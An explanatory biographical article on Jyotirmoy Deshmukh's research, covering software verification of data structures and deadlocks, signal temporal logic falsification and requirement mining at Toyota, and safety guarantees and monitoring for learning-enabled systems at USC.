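# Jyotirmoy Deshmukh: career and research, from software verification to Toyota and USC

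## Education and early research: proving software correct at Texas and Pennsylvania

Jyotirmoy V. Deshmukh is a computer scientist who works on ways to state exactly what a program, car or robot must do and to check that it does. The University of Southern California (USC) lists him as an associate professor of computer science and of electrical and computer engineering. He earned his PhD at the University of Texas at Austin in 2010, held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania, and worked as a principal research engineer at Toyota before moving to USC. This outline comes from the speaker's biography in UC Riverside's talk announcement, *Safe Autonomy through Neuro-symbolic AI and Statistical Reasoning* (2025).

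The announcement names no supervisors and gives no starting dates. Those details come from a weaker source, *Dr. Jyotirmoy Deshmukh*, a profile on ScholarLink, a site that helps applicants write statements of purpose. According to the profile, E. Allen Emerson advised the PhD, Rajeev Alur mentored the fellowship, and Deshmukh joined USC in August 2017 after five years at Toyota. His publications support the two names, since Emerson co-wrote the Texas papers this section draws on and Alur co-wrote the main ones from Pennsylvania.

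Deshmukh probably moved to Toyota in 2012, but the sources disagree. Counting back five years from August 2017 gives 2012, while ScholarLink's *Dr. Jyo Deshmukh*, a second profile on the same site, gives 2010. The later date fits better with his publication record. He still used a Texas address on a journal submission of June 2010, and dblp's bibliography, *Jyotirmoy V. Deshmukh*, lists his first paper with Alur in 2011 and his first on control systems in 2013.

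His early work was in formal verification, which uses mathematics or algorithms to prove that a system meets its specification, a requirement written in a formal language that a machine can check. A proof covers every input the specification allows, not just those somebody tries in testing. Emerson had helped found the field's best-known automatic branch, model checking, which he and Edmund Clarke devised in the early 1980s. In model checking, an algorithm examines all the states a system can reach and looks for one that breaks the specification. Emerson later shared the Turing Award for this work.

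Model checking works well on hardware circuits, which have finitely many states. It is harder to apply to software. Two of the main reasons are that programs run several threads at once and build data structures that can grow without limit. Deshmukh's dissertation, *Verification of sequential and concurrent libraries*, addresses both problems.

### Lists and trees of any size

A linked list is a chain of nodes, each holding some data and a pointer to the next node. The last pointer is null because nothing follows. In a tree, each node has pointers to several children. Software libraries supply procedures, known as methods, that insert nodes, delete them or reverse a list. A method's specification consists of a precondition, which describes the structure before the method runs, and a postcondition, which describes it afterwards. A typical requirement is that an acyclic list stays acyclic,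 because a program following the chain would go round for ever if a pointer led back to an earlier node.

The requirement is hard to verify because it must hold for lists of every length, and there are infinitely many. The general problem is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every method and every specification. A method with loops or recursion can use the data structure as scratch memory and so imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Such a method could be written so that it creates a cycle in the list if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether such methods keep lists acyclic could then decide whether any Turing machine halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

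Deshmukh made the question decidable by narrowing the class of methods. In *Automatic verification of parameterized data structures* (2006), Deshmukh, Emerson and Gupta did this for methods that use loops. These methods must terminate, draw their data values from a finite set, and move through the structure with one cursor, changing only nodes within a fixed distance of it. They may make only a fixed number of passes that change anything. The limits on cursors and passes are needed because a method with two independent cursors behaves like an automaton with two reading heads, and a method with unlimited changing passes has the power of a Turing machine confined to the length of its input. For both kinds of machine, it is undecidable whether the machine accepts at least one input.

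The central idea of Deshmukh and Emerson's *Verification of Recursive Methods on Tree-like Data Structures* (2009) is a bound on the number of destructive updates a method makes to each node. A destructive update changes a node's data or one of its pointers, deletes a node, or inserts a new one. Because the bound applies to each node separately, the total amount of work may still grow with the structure. A method that reverses a list of a million nodes is acceptable because it redirects each pointer once, but bubble sort is not, because the number of times it sweeps through the list grows with the list's length.

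Within these limits, finite automata can do the checking. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that changes state as it reads its input. A tree automaton starts at the root and passes a state down to each child; on a list, where every node has one successor, it reduces to an automaton that reads a string. The check combines three of them:

- one accepts if the input structure satisfies the precondition;
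- one, compiled from the program text, accepts if the output is exactly what the method would produce from that input;
- one accepts if the output violates the postcondition.

All three automata run together over a single structure that superimposes input and output. The combined automaton accepts only when all three accept, so whatever it accepts is a counterexample. If it accepts nothing, the method is correct for structures of every size. An algorithm can check this by searching the automaton's finite state diagram for an accepting route, without trying lists one by one.

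Deshmukh and colleagues work through insertion into an acyclic list. The insertion method moves the cursor from the head until it finds a given value, places a new node after that value, and stops. For example, inserting 6 after 5 in the list 3 → 5 → 8 gives a superimposed list in which nodes 3, 5 and 8 are black because they stay, the pointer from 5 to 8 is red because it disappears, and node 6 and the pointers 5 → 6 and 6 → 8 are green because they are new. The automaton for acyclicity stays in one state while it reads nodes and moves to a second state when it reaches null, so a list is acyclic exactly when the automaton reaches the second state. Here both the input and the output reach null, so this list is not a counterexample. The calculation for the combined automaton shows that no other list is a counterexample either.

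Now suppose the programmer had mistakenly pointed node 6 back to node 5. The input would still reach null, and the output would still match the faulty program, but the output would loop between nodes 5 and 6 forever. The combined automaton would accept, and the accepted structure would give the programmer a list on which the method fails.

The complexity is polynomial in the length of the method and the size of the specification, and linear for lists. The 2006 approach required someone to supply a proof that the method respected the bound on updates, which no algorithm can decide for arbitrary recursive methods. Deshmukh and Emerson removed this requirement by restricting the programming language. In their fragment of a C-like language, a recursive method takes one pointer as its argument, contains no loops, and calls itself at most once on each child. It can change a node when it first arrives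 and again after each call returns. On a binary tree, that allows at most three rounds of changes per node, so every method that fits the syntax meets the bound.

Their prototype verified three list methods in 0.8 to 1.6 seconds each, but checking that insertion keeps a binary tree acyclic took 329 seconds and about 2.5 gigabytes of memory, on a machine with six. Trees took longer because the automaton's alphabet grows exponentially with the number of children per node, so the method is polynomial only if that number is treated as a constant. The closest alternative, shape analysis, covered a broader class of methods but, according to Deshmukh and Emerson, gave approximate answers in double exponential time. Their own method gave exact answers and counterexamples, but for a smaller set of programs, which someone might first have to rewrite.

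### Contracts that prevent deadlock

The second half of the dissertation is about programs that run several threads at once. Programmers use locks to stop two threads from changing the same object simultaneously. Only one thread can hold a lock at a time, and any other thread that needs it must wait. A deadlock occurs if one thread holds lock A and waits for B while another holds B and waits for A, because neither can continue.

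Libraries hide their locks from the programmers who use them, which makes deadlocks hard to foresee. Deshmukh, Emerson and Sankaranarayanan, in *Symbolic Deadlock Analysis in Concurrent Libraries and their Clients* (2009), take their example from `EventQueue`, a class in Java's standard library for user interfaces. A queue can have a "next queue", and the methods `wakeup` and `postEventPrivate` each lock the queue they are called on and then the next one. Each method looks safe by itself, but a program can deadlock if it has two queues, *a* and *b*, and each is the other's next queue. If one thread calls `postEventPrivate` on *a* while another calls `wakeup` on *b*, the first can lock *a* and wait for *b* while the second locks *b* and waits for *a*, so neither can continue.

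Whether the deadlock can happen depends on aliasing, that is, on whether two expressions such as *b* and *a*.next refer to the same object. The analysis turns this into arithmetic. It gives every lock a whole-number rank and requires that a thread take locks in rising order:

rank(*a*) < rank(*a*.next) and rank(*b*) < rank(*b*.next).

Aliased expressions must have equal ranks. If only *a*.next is the same object as *b*, the ranks 1, 2 and 3 satisfy everything and there is no cycle. If *b*.next is also the same object as *a*, then rank(*a*) < rank(*b*) < rank(*a*), which is impossible, and the impossibility reveals the cycle. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution, performs the check. From the result the tool derives a contract for callers:

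*a* is not *b*.next, or *b* is not *a*.next.

A caller who meets at least one of this contract's two conditions cannot trigger the deadlock between these two methods, provided the caller's own locks do not interfere.

The number of possible aliasing patterns grows exponentially with the number of locks, but the tool can skip most of them. Adding aliases to a pattern that deadlocks never removes the deadlock, and removing aliases from a safe pattern never creates one, so checking one pattern settles many others. An earlier method by Amy Williams and colleagues approximated aliasing using the types of objects, which led to more false alarms.

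The prototype analysed over a million lines of widely used Java libraries in less than 50 minutes, as Deshmukh reports in *Verification of sequential and concurrent libraries*. The journal version, *Symbolic Modular Deadlock Analysis* (Deshmukh, Emerson and Sankaranarayanan, 2011), lists the results by library. Across 30 libraries, the counts add up to 18 distinct potential deadlocks and 24 false alarms. People had to sort the tool's output by hand, and it contained 324 different aliasing patterns for one underlying problem in `postEventPrivate`.

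Bug reports provide the best evidence that the warnings mattered. Deshmukh and colleagues searched the web and found seven reports, covering four of the libraries, in which real programs had deadlocked by violating the contracts that the tool inferred. These reports show that the tool finds deadlocks that occur in practice, but not what share of them it finds. It will miss some because it cuts off its analysis of recursive methods at a fixed depth, ignores threads that a library method starts, and detects only deadlocks that come from cycles of locks. The journal version adds rules for threads that pause until another thread signals them, but Deshmukh and colleagues describe these rules as heuristics and had not yet built them into the tool.

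### Machines that transform strings

At Pennsylvania, Deshmukh moved from checking particular programs to studying the abstract machines used in such checks. Alur worked in this field and, according to the Simons Foundation's *Rajeev Alur*, introduced several automata that became standard models, including timed automata for real-time systems and hybrid automata for software that interacts with a physical environment.

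The first joint paper by Alur and Deshmukh that dblp lists is "Nondeterministic Streaming String Transducers", published in 2011. A transducer is an automaton that reads an input and produces an output. In the dissertation, the automaton compiled from a list method could only check an output supplied to it. A streaming string transducer reads its input once, from left to right, and builds the output in a fixed number of string variables. At each letter it can extend or join the variables, but it cannot use the same variable twice in one step or inspect the variables' contents.

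One variable, *x*, is enough to reverse a string. Each new letter goes in front of the letters already in *x*. On the input "abc", *x* becomes "a", then "ba", then "cba", which is the output. A finite-state machine that must write its output from left to right as it reads cannot reverse strings of every length, because the first letter of the output is the last letter of the input.

A nondeterministic machine may have several permitted moves at a given step, so one input can have several outputs. For example, a machine with two variables, *x* and *y*, can append each input letter to either one and then output *x* followed by *y*. Given "ab", it can output "ab", or it can put "a" in *y* and "b" in *x* and output "ba".

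Cost register automata replace the strings with numbers. Such a machine also reads its input once, but it computes a cost for the whole string, using a fixed set of numerical registers that it updates with chosen operations such as addition or taking a minimum. The values in the registers cannot affect which step it takes next. For example, a toll road might charge 3 for each trip, T, but only 1 per trip if the driver buys a pass, P, by the end of the month. The machine keeps one register for each price. After "TT" the registers hold 6 and 2. If the string ends there, the cost is 6. If a P follows, the machine switches to the second register and the cost is 2, so the pass changes the price of the earlier trips without the machine having to reread them.

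Alur, Loris D'Antoni, Deshmukh, Mukund Raghothaman and Yifei Yuan released this work in 2011 and published it in 2013 at the conference Logic in Computer Science as "Regular Functions and Cost Register Automata". Raghothaman was then Alur's doctoral student. He joined USC's computer science faculty in 2019, and dblp lists further papers that he and Deshmukh wrote at USC.

TRANSIT, a more practical project from the same group, also appeared in 2013, with Abhishek Udupa as first author. It let programmers describe a communication protocol partly through fragments of example runs. A tool inferred the missing rules from these fragments, and a model checker then tested the completed protocol against its specification.

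## Toyota: writing requirements for engine control and searching for failures

After working on software libraries, Deshmukh moved to the Toyota Technical Center, the carmaker's North American research and development centre. He was a principal research engineer there, working on powertrain control, the software that runs a car's engine and transmission. He probably joined in 2012, since *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2016) dates his Pennsylvania fellowship to 2010–2012. His co-authors at Toyota included James Kapinski, Xiaoqing Jin, Hisahiro Ito, Koichi Ueda and Ken Butts.

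An engine and its controller form a cyber-physical system, in which software controls a physical process. Engineers usually model both before they build anything, often in Simulink, a block-diagram language. One part of the model describes the physics, such as the flow of air into the engine, and another describes the controller. The model is closed-loop because the controller's commands change the engine, and sensor readings from the engine change the next commands. Engineers then simulate the model under conditions they choose by hand. Throttle angle and engine speed vary continuously, so any finite number of simulations leaves nearly all possible conditions untried.

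A proof would cover every case, but the methods Deshmukh had used at Texas search a finite diagram and do not work on engine models, which mix continuously varying quantities, such as pressure, with abrupt switches, such as a change of gear. Verifying such hybrid systems is undecidable in general, and the tools for special cases cannot handle most engines. SpaceEx, for example, assumes linear equations. *PWA Approximations for a Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark* (Deshmukh, 2015) calls that assumption usually unrealistic for car models. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems*, by Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues, adds that industrial models contain look-up tables, variable delays and components for which no equations are available. Simplifying such a model enough to prove something about it tends to produce false alarms.

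Often there is also no specification to prove. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015) report in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* that they had seen requirements in the car industry as vague as "better fuel-efficiency" and "signal should eventually settle". Old code that engineers had refined over many years normally had no written requirements.

### Measuring how close a run comes to failure

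Much of Deshmukh's Toyota work uses signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time, with explicit time limits. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in 2004 for electronic circuits. The simplest STL formula is an inequality about a signal, such as *x* < 10. Larger formulas combine inequalities using "and", "or" and "not", and the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time interval. The formula □[1,2] (*x* < 10) means that *x* is always below 10 from 1 to 2 seconds. Operators can also be nested, so an engineer can require that whenever the driver presses the pedal in the first ten seconds, the error falls below 0.1 within two seconds.

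A run of the model either satisfies a formula or does not, but a plain yes or no gives little help to someone looking for failures. Robustness is a number saying by how much a recorded run satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) an STL requirement. A program computes it from the innermost part of the formula outwards:

- for an inequality such as *e* < 0.05, take the margin at that moment, 0.05 − *e*;
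- for "not", reverse the sign;
- for "and", take the smaller of the two values;
- for "always", take the smallest value in the interval, and for "eventually", the largest.

Suppose that the air-fuel ratio error, the gap between the actual and intended proportions of air to fuel, must always stay below 0.05. A run with errors of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 has margins of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, so its robustness is 0.01. A run whose largest error is 0.07 has a robustness of 0.05 − 0.07 = −0.02 and violates the requirement.

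Robustness is harder to interpret when a requirement mixes units. Suppose a car must stay below 120 mph and its engine below 4,500 rpm. A run that peaks at 110 mph and 4,450 rpm has margins of 10 and 50, so its robustness is 10, the smaller of the two, although the engine speed is proportionally much closer to its limit. Breach, a tool by Alexandre Donzé of UC Berkeley, lets users weight the margins to correct for this.

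Falsification means searching for an input that makes a system violate its specification, and robustness turns the search into a minimisation problem. The engineer first describes the permitted inputs with a few numbers, such as the height and period of a series of throttle pulses. The tool picks values, simulates the model and computes the robustness of the run. An optimiser then picks new values to try to lower it. In the air-fuel example, it is better to continue from throttle pulses that give a robustness of 0.01 than from pulses that give 0.03, even though both runs pass. The search stops when the robustness falls below zero or the tool reaches its limit on time or simulations.

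Kapinski and colleagues tried four tools on a model of a fuel controller. The air-fuel ratio had to stay within 2% of its target from the eleventh second onwards, with a sensor error of up to 1%. Breach found a violation in about 30 seconds and S-TaLiRo, a similar tool, in about 400. RRT-REX, which also tries to spread its simulations across the model's possible states, took 325 seconds on average.

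The fourth tool, S3CAM, could not represent the delay before exhaust gas reaches the sensor, so it worked on a simplified model. It ran out of memory without finding a violation. It found one, in about 30 seconds, only after the researchers doubled the permitted sensor error and shortened the run from 50 seconds to 15. The first attempt did not show that the controller was safe, because a failed search shows only that one tool found nothing with one group of settings. The other tools found violations in the fuller model.

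### Getting requirements out of the model

Falsification needs a requirement to start from. Jin, Donzé, Deshmukh and Sanjit Seshia, also of Berkeley, devised a way to get one from the model itself. Requirement mining means inferring from a system's behaviour the tightest specification that it appears to satisfy. The engineer supplies a template, which is an STL formula with blanks, such as "the speed always stays below __". The algorithm then fills in the blanks:

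1. Simulate the model at least once.
2. Find the tightest values that every run so far satisfies.
3. Try to falsify the resulting requirement.
4. If a run violates it, add that run to the collection and return to step 2, which loosens the requirement. If the search finds no violation, stop.

For example, if the first run peaks at 90 mph, the algorithm proposes a limit just above 90. If the falsifier then finds a run that reaches 130, the limit moves to just above 130 and the search repeats. The values have to be tight because loose ones produce requirements that are true but useless. In the conference version of the work, Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013) give the example that a car never exceeds the speed of light.

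Step 2 could be slow, because the number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of blanks. But many templates are monotonic. For example, if a car never exceeds 100 mph, it never exceeds 101 either. For these templates, the algorithm can use binary search, halving the range of possible values at each step. An SMT solver, the kind of program Deshmukh had used to find deadlocks, checks whether a template is monotonic. The solver took around a tenth of a second on each of the four sample formulas that Jin and colleagues list. It cannot give an answer for every template, because checking monotonicity is undecidable in general.

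The simplest case study was a model of a four-speed automatic transmission. The algorithm mined limits of 155.5 mph for vehicle speed and 4,857 rpm for engine speed, which are correct because holding the throttle fully open produces the maximum of both. When one number described the throttle input, the algorithm needed 120 simulations and under two minutes. With four numbers, it needed 2,362 simulations and over 17 minutes for the same answer. It also found that the car could not reach 100 mph in less than 12.2 seconds.

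Requirements about gear changes were harder to mine. The template required the car, once in second gear, to stay there for at least some length of time. The mined minimum was 1.05 seconds when the falsifier started from 5 random inputs, 0.14 seconds with 100, and about 0.06 with 1,000. So the earlier requirements were false, even though the searches had found no violations of them. The searches missed violations because gears are whole numbers. A small change in the throttle usually leaves the gear, and therefore the robustness, unchanged, so the optimiser has no direction to follow.

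On a fuel-control model, mining exposed a trade-off between accuracy and speed. The air-fuel ratio settled to within 0.005 of its target after 1.405 seconds, or to within 0.0075 after 1.244 seconds. An engineer would choose between these pairs of values based on whether accuracy or speed mattered more.

The strongest evidence that the method is useful comes from an experimental Toyota controller for the air supply of a diesel engine, with a Simulink model of more than 4,000 blocks. To find the highest pressure in the engine's air intake, the algorithm discarded seven candidate requirements and kept the eighth, after 7,000 simulations over 13 hours. The team then tried to mine a requirement for how quickly the pressure settled. After four rounds, the proposed settling time had moved almost to the end of the simulation, and the error was still too large. The falsifier had found an input that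 made the pressure oscillate without settling. The designers confirmed that the bug was real, and the team traced it to a wrong value in a look-up table. On a corrected version with about 3,000 blocks, 18 rounds of mining over nine hours found no such oscillation.

The bug came to light because the designers knew the pressure should settle. Mining alone shows what a model does, including its mistakes, and someone still has to decide whether the model should behave that way. In their position paper, Jin and colleagues therefore treat mined formulas as drafts for an engineer to refine. People must also write the templates, and they list mining without templates as an open question.

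### A public benchmark

For commercial reasons, the mining papers left out the numerical limits for the diesel engine, and outside researchers could not test their tools on Toyota's own models. Jin, Deshmukh, Kapinski, Ueda and Butts therefore published a set of realistic but manageable problems. *Powertrain control verification benchmark* (2014) presents three models of a fuel control system, along with requirements in STL. The most detailed model includes delays and look-up tables. The intermediate one combines nonlinear equations with a controller that reads its sensors at intervals, and the simplest uses only polynomial equations. The controller switches between modes for startup, normal driving, high power and sensor failure. A typical requirement is that the air-fuel ratio return to within 2% of its target soon after the driver presses the pedal, and stay there.

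In 2015 Duggirala, Fan and colleagues at the University of Illinois were the first to verify one of the models, the polynomial one. *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge* describes how they used a tool named C2E2, which simulates a run from one starting state and widens the simulated path into a tube that is guaranteed to contain every run starting nearby. If enough tubes cover all the starting states and stay within the permitted range, the requirement holds. The tool proved seven properties in 10 to 12 minutes each and refuted three stricter ones in under a minute each. The proofs cover 20 seconds of selected driving patterns, and C2E2 could not handle the delays and look-up tables in the more detailed models.

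Roohi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark*, ran many simulations of the most detailed model. From these they drew a statistical conclusion, rather than a certain one, that covers at least 98% of the possible initial operating conditions.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify hybrid systems, still includes the fuel controller in its falsification category. For the 2018 competition, *Results on the Falsification Benchmarks* (Dokhanchi, 2018) reports that S-TaLiRo found a sequence of throttle positions that violated one of the powertrain requirements. The organisers now set tighter error limits than the original 2%. According to *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), the error must stay below 0.7% of the target between seconds 11 and 50, in both normal and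 high-power driving. In normal driving, it must also be below 0.8% from one to five seconds after a sudden throttle change.

Eight tools entered the 2026 falsification category, and several no longer rely on robustness alone. ATheNA combines robustness with a measure that its developers wrote by hand after studying each model. For the requirement about sudden throttle changes, it gives robustness a weight of only 0.2. CRLFal, a new entrant, trains a neural network to choose inputs and rewards it according to which parts of a run bring a violation closer. Some tools cannot attempt every requirement. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that FalCAuN's time steps are too coarse for formulas with limits as short as 0.05 seconds, such as the one that defines a sudden throttle change.

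### Guessing a safety certificate and checking it

Deshmukh and Kapinski also looked for a way to use simulations in proofs, working with Sriram Sankaranarayanan, Deshmukh's co-author on deadlocks, and Nikos Aréchiga. Their approach relies on a barrier certificate, a function *B* that assigns a number to every state of the system. It proves safety if it meets three conditions:

- *B* is zero or negative at every starting state;
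- *B* is positive at every unsafe state;
- wherever *B* equals zero, the system's motion makes *B* decrease.

To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the system would have to cross the boundary where *B* is zero while *B* is rising. The last condition rules that out for runs of any length.

Such a function is hard to find, so the method uses simulations to produce a candidate. It fixes the general form of the function, for example *W* = *a*·*d*² + *b*·*d*·*θ* + *c*·*θ*², where *d* and *θ* describe the state and the coefficients *a*, *b* and *c* are unknown. *W* must be positive and must fall along every run. Because *W* must be positive, a simulated state with *d* = 1 and *θ* = 0.5 gives the constraint *a* + 0.5*b* + 0.25*c* > 0. Thousands of simulated states give thousands of such constraints, all linear in the coefficients, and a standard linear programming solver can find coefficients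 that satisfy them.

The result is a guess, because it fits only the states that the simulations visited. The SMT solver dReal then searches the region of interest for any state where *W* fails to fall. If it finds one, the method simulates from that state, adds the new constraints and produces a new guess. If no such state exists, the method looks for a threshold *ℓ* such that *W* is below *ℓ* at all the starting states and above it at all the unsafe ones. Then *B* = *W* − *ℓ* is the certificate. A bad guess slows the method but cannot produce a false proof, since the solver checks every state in the region.

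Kapinski and colleagues report a proof that a simplified fuel controller with four state variables keeps the air-fuel ratio within 10% of its target if the engine starts close to its resting point. Finding the function used in the proof took about 24 minutes and 258,078 simulated states, and checking it took another 19 minutes. The team had to hold the throttle and engine speed constant and remove the exhaust delay. They rated the technique's maturity at 1 out of 5, compared with 4 for Breach and S-TaLiRo.

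After Deshmukh moved to USC, he and three Toyota researchers applied the idea to a learning-enabled component, a part of a system whose behaviour is learned from data. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) examines whether a car and the neural network steering it stay safe together. Most earlier work had analysed networks in isolation.

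The car moves at constant speed, and its state is its distance from the intended path and the angle between its heading and the path. The network takes these two errors as inputs and outputs a steering command. It has one hidden layer, which the researchers varied from 10 to 1,000 neurons. They trained it with an evolutionary search that repeatedly altered the network's parameters and kept changes that made the car follow a path more closely. For the proof, the path was a straight line. The car started within 1 unit of the line and about 11 degrees of its direction, and had to stay within 5 units and just under 90 degrees.

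The method found a certificate for each size of network. These are some of the average times over 30 experiments:

| Neurons in hidden layer | Average total time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 35 |
| 300 | 746 |
| 500 | 643 |
| 700 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 153 |

Tuncali and colleagues conclude that the method scales well with the number of neurons. The times support this only loosely, since a network with 300 neurons took almost five times as long as one with 1,000. The slow cases came from dReal, whose search strategy sometimes performs badly. The experiments also don't show how the method would perform with more state variables, because the car never had more than two. The proof assumes that the network in the finished car computes exactly the same function as the one given to the solver. The team next planned to train networks and satisfy safety guarantees at the same time, and a Toyota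 patent from 2022 covers safety-aware training.

Verification of neural network controllers has since become an established field with its own ARCH-COMP category. In 2025, the category's seventh edition included five tools and 12 benchmarks. The falsification category now also includes a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network, which retains information about earlier inputs. The 2018 paper had left such networks for future work. Tools in the falsification category search for failures but do not prove their absence. The verification tools, like the 2018 method, start from equations for the physical system, so their proofs apply to a real machine only as far as the equations describe it.

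## USC research: guarantees for machines that learn

At USC, Deshmukh has worked mainly on systems with learning-enabled components. Like Toyota's engine controllers, these systems often lack both a compact model and a complete written requirement. A neural network can have millions of parameters, and its effect on a car depends on surroundings for which nobody has equations. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A person demonstrating a task to a robot does not list everything the robot must avoid. Deshmukh and his collaborators therefore specify the parts of the requirement that they can, and often use recorded or simulated runs in place of a model.

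### Teaching robots with demonstrations and rules

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm gradually finds a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward. Rewards are hard to design by hand, and poorly designed ones can produce a policy that is unsafe or never finishes the task. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the rewards from people's demonstrations, but it can need many demonstrations, and these are often imperfect.

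*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) combines demonstrations with a few STL requirements. For a robot crossing a grid, the requirements were to always avoid obstacles, to eventually reach the goal, and to reach it quickly. The first is hard, meaning the robot must never break it, and the other two are soft. The user also states which requirements depend on others. Here, reaching the goal depends on avoiding obstacles, and reaching it quickly depends on both.

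A requirement's weight is the total number of requirements minus the number it depends on, so these three have weights of 3, 2 and 1. The program rescales the weights, multiplies each by the demonstration's robustness for that requirement, and adds up the results to score the demonstration. If the demonstration is good, the program gives every state along its path part of the score, with larger shares nearer the end. If it breaks a hard requirement, the program penalizes only the states where that happens, because the rest of the path may still be useful. The program then combines the rewards from all the demonstrations, counting those with higher scores more heavily.

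The algorithm also uses STL during training. At each step, it adds the robustness of the robot's path so far to the reward, and it ends the attempt if the path breaks a hard requirement.

Puranic and colleagues compared their method with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established alternative. The tasks included Frozen Lake, in which the robot crosses a grid with holes, and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. These are the numbers of demonstrations each method used:

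| Task | With STL | Established method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 3 | 70 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 5 | 150 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 4 | 150 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | 5 | 800 |
| Mountain Car | 2–3 | 10–20 |

The two methods were not compared on quite equal terms. Only the STL method received written requirements, which supplied much of what the other method had to infer, but some of its demonstrations were flawed, while the established method's were all optimal. The tasks were small, and for Frozen Lake and Mountain Car an algorithm supplied the demonstrations instead of a person. The team checked the final policies by running them and did not prove that they met the requirements.

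The same three researchers extended the method to continuous and random environments in 2021, and then to simulated robot arms in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023). Writing STL formulas takes expertise, so *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022) explores learning the formulas themselves from a user's words and demonstrations. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) continues the research on inferring formulas from demonstrations.

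### Checking what a detector reports

A camera-based detector turns each video frame into a list of objects. Each object has a category (such as "cyclist"), a confidence level and a bounding box, a rectangle around it in the image. A tracker then gives each object an identity number so that other software can follow it from frame to frame. STL is a poor fit for this output because it describes a fixed set of signals, while the number of objects keeps changing. It also has no way to compare an object in one frame with an object in another.

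Deshmukh helped develop Timed Quality Temporal Logic, which adds phrases such as "for every object in this frame", and a later extension describes how bounding boxes overlap. PerceMon, a tool by Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), does runtime monitoring with these logics, meaning that it checks a specification while the system is operating. One of its sample requirements can be put in words as follows:

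> If the detector reports an object with confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, the same object must appear in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7.

For example, a detector violates the requirement if it reports a cyclist in the middle of the image with confidence 0.4 in one frame and 0.9 in the next. The requirement exempts the edges of the image because objects enter the view there. A second requirement is that an object's bounding boxes in consecutive frames overlap by at least 30%, because a box that jumps can make the tracker confuse two objects.

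Nobody has to label the images with the right answers to check these requirements, but they test consistency rather than accuracy. A detector that never detects a cyclist satisfies both, and a detector that works perfectly can violate the first when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car.

Balakrishnan and colleagues connected PerceMon to the CARLA driving simulator and YOLO, a widely used object detector. In one scene a cyclist crossed a badly lit road after sunset, and in another a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly stepped out. The experiments measured the monitor's speed, not the share of detector errors it caught. Checking the first requirement took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and 540 microseconds with ten. That is fast enough for video, but the time grows exponentially with the number of objects that a formula compares at once.

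The next logic from the same collaboration can express more properties of the regions that objects occupy. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* that this makes monitoring require a lot of computation in general.

### Predicting failures at a chosen error rate

PerceMon reports problems in frames that the detector has already processed. A predictive monitor instead forecasts the rest of a run, so there is time to react. The forecast usually comes from a neural network and may be wrong, so the monitor also needs an estimate of how reliable the forecast is.

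Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) address this in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to bound the next one with a guaranteed probability. They train a network to forecast runs, then apply it to a separate set of calibration runs with known outcomes and calculate how much each forecast overestimated the actual run's robustness.

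Suppose there are 99 calibration runs and the acceptable error rate is 5%. Adding one to the number of runs, multiplying by 95% and rounding up gives 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest overestimate. If that is 0.5 and the monitor predicts a robustness of 0.8 for a new run, the true robustness is at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 with probability at least 95%. Since 0.3 is positive, the monitor can clear the run. If the prediction were 0.4, the lower limit would be −0.1, and the monitor could not rule out a violation.

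If the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100. In 95 of those places it is no larger than the bound, which gives the 95% guarantee. This holds regardless of how the network works, though a poor network produces a larger bound. At a 5% error rate, the method needs at least 19 calibration runs to produce a finite bound.

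The 95% is an average over the new run and the random choice of calibration runs. For a particular set of 99 calibration runs, the true figure will typically be within about two percentage points of 95%. The 95% also does not apply separately to the runs that the monitor clears. If the monitor clears only a fifth of all runs, the permitted 5% of errors could all be among them, and up to a quarter of the cleared runs could fail.

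Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 manoeuvring to avoid hitting the ground. The aircraft had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. The overestimate stayed within the bound in 96 of the 100 test runs, close to the intended 95%, and every run that the monitor cleared met the requirement.

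They also tried bounding the aircraft's altitude at each of the 200 future time steps and calculating the worst robustness consistent with those bounds. This shows which part of a requirement is at risk, but it divides the 5% error rate among the 200 steps. That makes the bounds more conservative and raises the minimum number of calibration runs from 19 to 3,999.

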